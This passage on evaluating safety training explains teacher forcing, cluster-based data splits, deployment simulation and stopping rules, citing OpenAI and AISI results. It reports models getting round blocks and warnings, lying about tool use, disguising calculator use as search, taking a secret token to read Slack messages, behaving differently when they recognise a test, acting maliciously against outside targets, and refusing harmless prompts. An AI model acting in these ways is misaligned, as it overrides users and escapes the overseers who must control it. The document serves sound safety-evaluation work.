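None of this proves that total harm has fallen. Suppose the old model gives each of ten harmful answers to a prompt 2% of the time, for a harm rate of 20%. If training makes nine of them a hundred times less likely and the tenth twenty times more likely, the average Δ is −3.8, but the harm rate doubles to about 40%. The developer should therefore look for individual failures that became more likely. This check will miss the increase if the tenth answer isn't in the log, because every recorded failure will have become rarer.

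Teacher forcing is therefore better for rejecting models than for approving them. If held-out failures are as likely as before, training probably hasn't worked. A fall in the probability of safe responses is harder to interpret, since it happened even in the run by Razin and colleagues that raised refusal rates most.

### Splitting the records

These scores mean little if the held-out records are near-copies of the training records, and failures tend to come in clusters. One user may try forty versions of a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training, and thousands of people may then copy it from a forum. If the developer holds out a random 20% of rows, a held-out record from a cluster of ten almost certainly has a close relative in the training set. The developer should split by something larger than a row:

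- **Incident.** All records of one event stay together, including retries and any safe response that someone wrote as a correction.
- **User.** The same person often returns with the same request in similar words.
- **Prompt family.** Prompts that share a template or an attack technique stay together.
- **Date.** The newest records go into the test set, because the released model will face requests that nobody has written yet.

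The strictest split puts records on the same side if any chain of shared incidents, users or families connects them. One popular jailbreak may connect most of the archive. If so, the developer can make a separate split for each criterion, train a model on each, and rely on the worst result. The developer needs a third set of records to choose between training settings, because the best of many runs on the test set will look good partly by luck.

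Clusters also reduce the amount of evidence. If each cluster has m records, and results within a cluster have a correlation of ρ, then n records are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. A thousand held-out failures in 20 families of 50, with ρ = 0.5, are worth only about 39.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September 2026, contains examples of such splits. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak set came from an attacking model that had supplied no training data. OpenAI also built some tests after Astra's training ended. In one, where an automatic reviewer has just blocked a command, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In another, where the model meets a warning or access restriction during office work, Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. These tests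 sampled new behaviour, but a developer can split stored records by attacker or date in the same way.

### Needless refusal and lost ability

The developer also needs harmless prompts, especially ones that share topics or wording with the failures, to detect whether the model refuses everything. Sampling responses to these prompts is much less risky, since an answer to a question about removing a wasps' nest is unlikely to be dangerous.

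Small tests often miss modest changes. Suppose training raises refusals of harmless prompts from 1% to 3%. The developer would need to try about 760 prompts on each model for an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. With 250 prompts on each, the chance is about a third.

OpenAI plots how safely each model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is with legitimate ones, and finds that Astra improved on both. OpenAI also looks for excessive or judgmental caveats, which don't show up in a count of refusals.

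To check whether training has reduced a model's abilities, a developer can run multiple-choice exams by teacher forcing, which measures the probability of each answer without generating any text. Open-ended tests require the model to generate answers, and the length of those answers can distort the scores. On HealthBench, a test of health advice, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.6 and the older GPT-5.5 scored 58.4. But Sol's answers were 24% shorter, and longer answers have more chances to satisfy the marking criteria. After an adjustment for length, Sol scored 57.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 56.5. Safety training that shortens answers could similarly lower a model's score without reducing its ability.

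### OpenAI's deployment simulation

To find out what a new model would say, the developer has to let it write. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this with old conversations:

1. They draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest. Software removes account identifiers and identifying details before anyone uses the data.
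2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. A grading model with a fixed prompt labels the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders label replies from real traffic, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The simulation covers only one reply per conversation. In early trials, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

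Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories, from hate to false claims about tool use. They left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and users who had not agreed to this use of their data, so the rates describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or about 7. The table shows some of Williams and colleagues' results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means using the browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search.

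| Category | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, but its forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. Forecasts were also too low in 8 of the 11 categories of disallowed content, which is dangerous for a release decision because it makes the model look safer than it is.

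Forecasting that the new model will fail as often as the old one takes much less compute than simulation. Williams and colleagues found that simulation was closer to the real failure rate than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but no better on average. Among the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation was closer in 8. Training on recorded failures should change some rates a lot, so simulation may be more useful there than the overall average suggests.

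They also compared simulation with a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models fail, which resembles an archive of recorded failures. Across three releases, the rate of some type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes and the difficult prompts predicted 7, which suggests that replaying old failures is a poor guide to what will happen in ordinary traffic.

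Williams and colleagues registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release, then improved their software and registered new forecasts afterwards. They did not look at the real rates until the following day, so the forecasts were still blind.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live service. Williams and colleagues found this by having GPT-5.4 answer its own users' messages again and comparing the results with its real rates. If the simulation had matched the live service perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Before releasing a new model, a developer can run the same check on the old one, since its real rates are already available.

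OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies contains one case on average and has a 37% chance of containing none.

### Simulated tools and test awareness

Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model supply the tool results. This model could consult the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and read-only network services to make the results realistic. Stored results stop applying once an agent acts differently than it did in the original run, and generating new ones partly solves this problem.

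The test used about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees. A judge model saw a real and a simulated ending to the same run and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had no extra information. When the simulator had all the extra information, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI later used the method to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 old coding tasks. Its monitor raised 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 for Sol. In one flagged run, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Astra had more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, even though it had fewer overall.

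A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Realistic conversations make tests harder to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to spot tests, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests. This advantage may be shrinking, however. OpenAI found signs of test awareness in Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of simulated runs, compared with 0.76% of the original runs, which came from several models. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol on tasks where neither model's reasoning showed such signs. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found even more signs of test awareness in Astra's successor.

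### Using public conversations

A developer whose archive contains only incidents can't draw a random sample of ordinary messages from it, but could use WildChat instead, a collection of a million conversations that users agreed to make public in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had three models rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI traffic. The WildChat results correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time.

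In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models and found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Outside testers usually can't see a model's private reasoning, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment only from 3.6 to 4.0.

WildChat is a weaker guide to agents. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for six categories related to agents' work than for the others. This is hard to reconcile with an average of 3.6 across eight categories that include those six, so the size of the gap is unclear. Some gap is unsurprising because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

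### Stored records or new replies

| | Scoring stored records | Generating new replies |
|---|---|---|
| New unsafe text | None | Some, at the new model's own rate |
| What it measures | The probability of known responses | How often the model fails on the sampled prompts |
| Main blind spot | Failures that nobody recorded | Failures too rare for the sample |
| With agents | Stored results stop applying when the agent acts differently | Somebody has to simulate the tools |
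| Most useful for | Rejecting bad models early | Estimating failure rates before release |

A simulation can produce a considerable amount of unsafe text. The forecasts by Williams and colleagues for GPT-5.4 add up to about 220 labels per 100,000 replies across the 11 categories of disallowed content. A simulation with 200,000 replies would therefore produce up to 440 disallowed replies, about 16 of them with sexual content involving minors. That may be acceptable for insults, but perhaps not for weapon instructions or material that is illegal to create.

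### Small samples with a stopping rule

A middle course is to generate a small number of replies in a contained setting and stop early if the model does badly. The developer first chooses a harm rate p to rule out and a number of failures k to tolerate. The required number of replies is the smallest n for which

Σ_{j=0..k} C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n−j) ≤ 0.05.

The left-hand side is the chance that a model with harm rate p would fail at most k times. With k = 0, n is about 3/p, as in the earlier section on rare harms. The developer then grades each reply before sampling the next, and stops once there are more than k failures.

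In the table, a "good model" is one whose true harm rate is a fifth of the limit.

| Failures tolerated | Replies to show a rate below 1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.01% | Chance that a good model passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 | 47,000 | 76% |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 63,000 | 87% |

If the grader catches every failure, a test that tolerates k failures produces at most k + 1 harmful replies, however bad the model is. A model with a harm rate of 20% would fail the zero-tolerance test after about five replies. Tolerating one or two failures takes more replies but makes the developer less likely to reject a good model by chance.

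Real graders make mistakes. The judge described earlier catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones, so it would flag about 60 of 3,000 safe replies. A person or a better grader would have to check those. The developer would also need about 3,300 replies without a confirmed failure, because the judge misses a tenth of the harmful ones.

The developer can reduce the harm from each reply by simulating all tools, restricting access to the output and deleting it after grading. Cutting a reply off after a sentence or two often shows whether the model has agreed to help, before it gives any dangerous detail, but this misses models that apologise first and then answer.

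Sampling risky topics more heavily also reduces the number of replies needed. If 2% of traffic concerns dangerous topics, 3,000 replies on them without a failure show that those topics add less than 0.002 percentage points to the overall harm rate. A random sample of all traffic would need about 150,000 replies to include that many on dangerous topics. The other 98% of traffic still needs its own sample.

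Finding new kinds of failure takes more data than bounding the rate of known ones. When Williams and colleagues audited 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, they assumed they would notice any new misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. To have a 99.5% chance of appearing that often, a behaviour must occur in about 0.003% of conversations, which gives about 20 expected cases.

The limits in the table apply only to situations like the ones in the sample. OpenAI gave Astra very hard hacking exercises that included a planted system it was not supposed to attack, and Astra never attacked it. The UK's AI Security Institute ran different simulated exercises, in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it took such actions in 2 of 500 runs.
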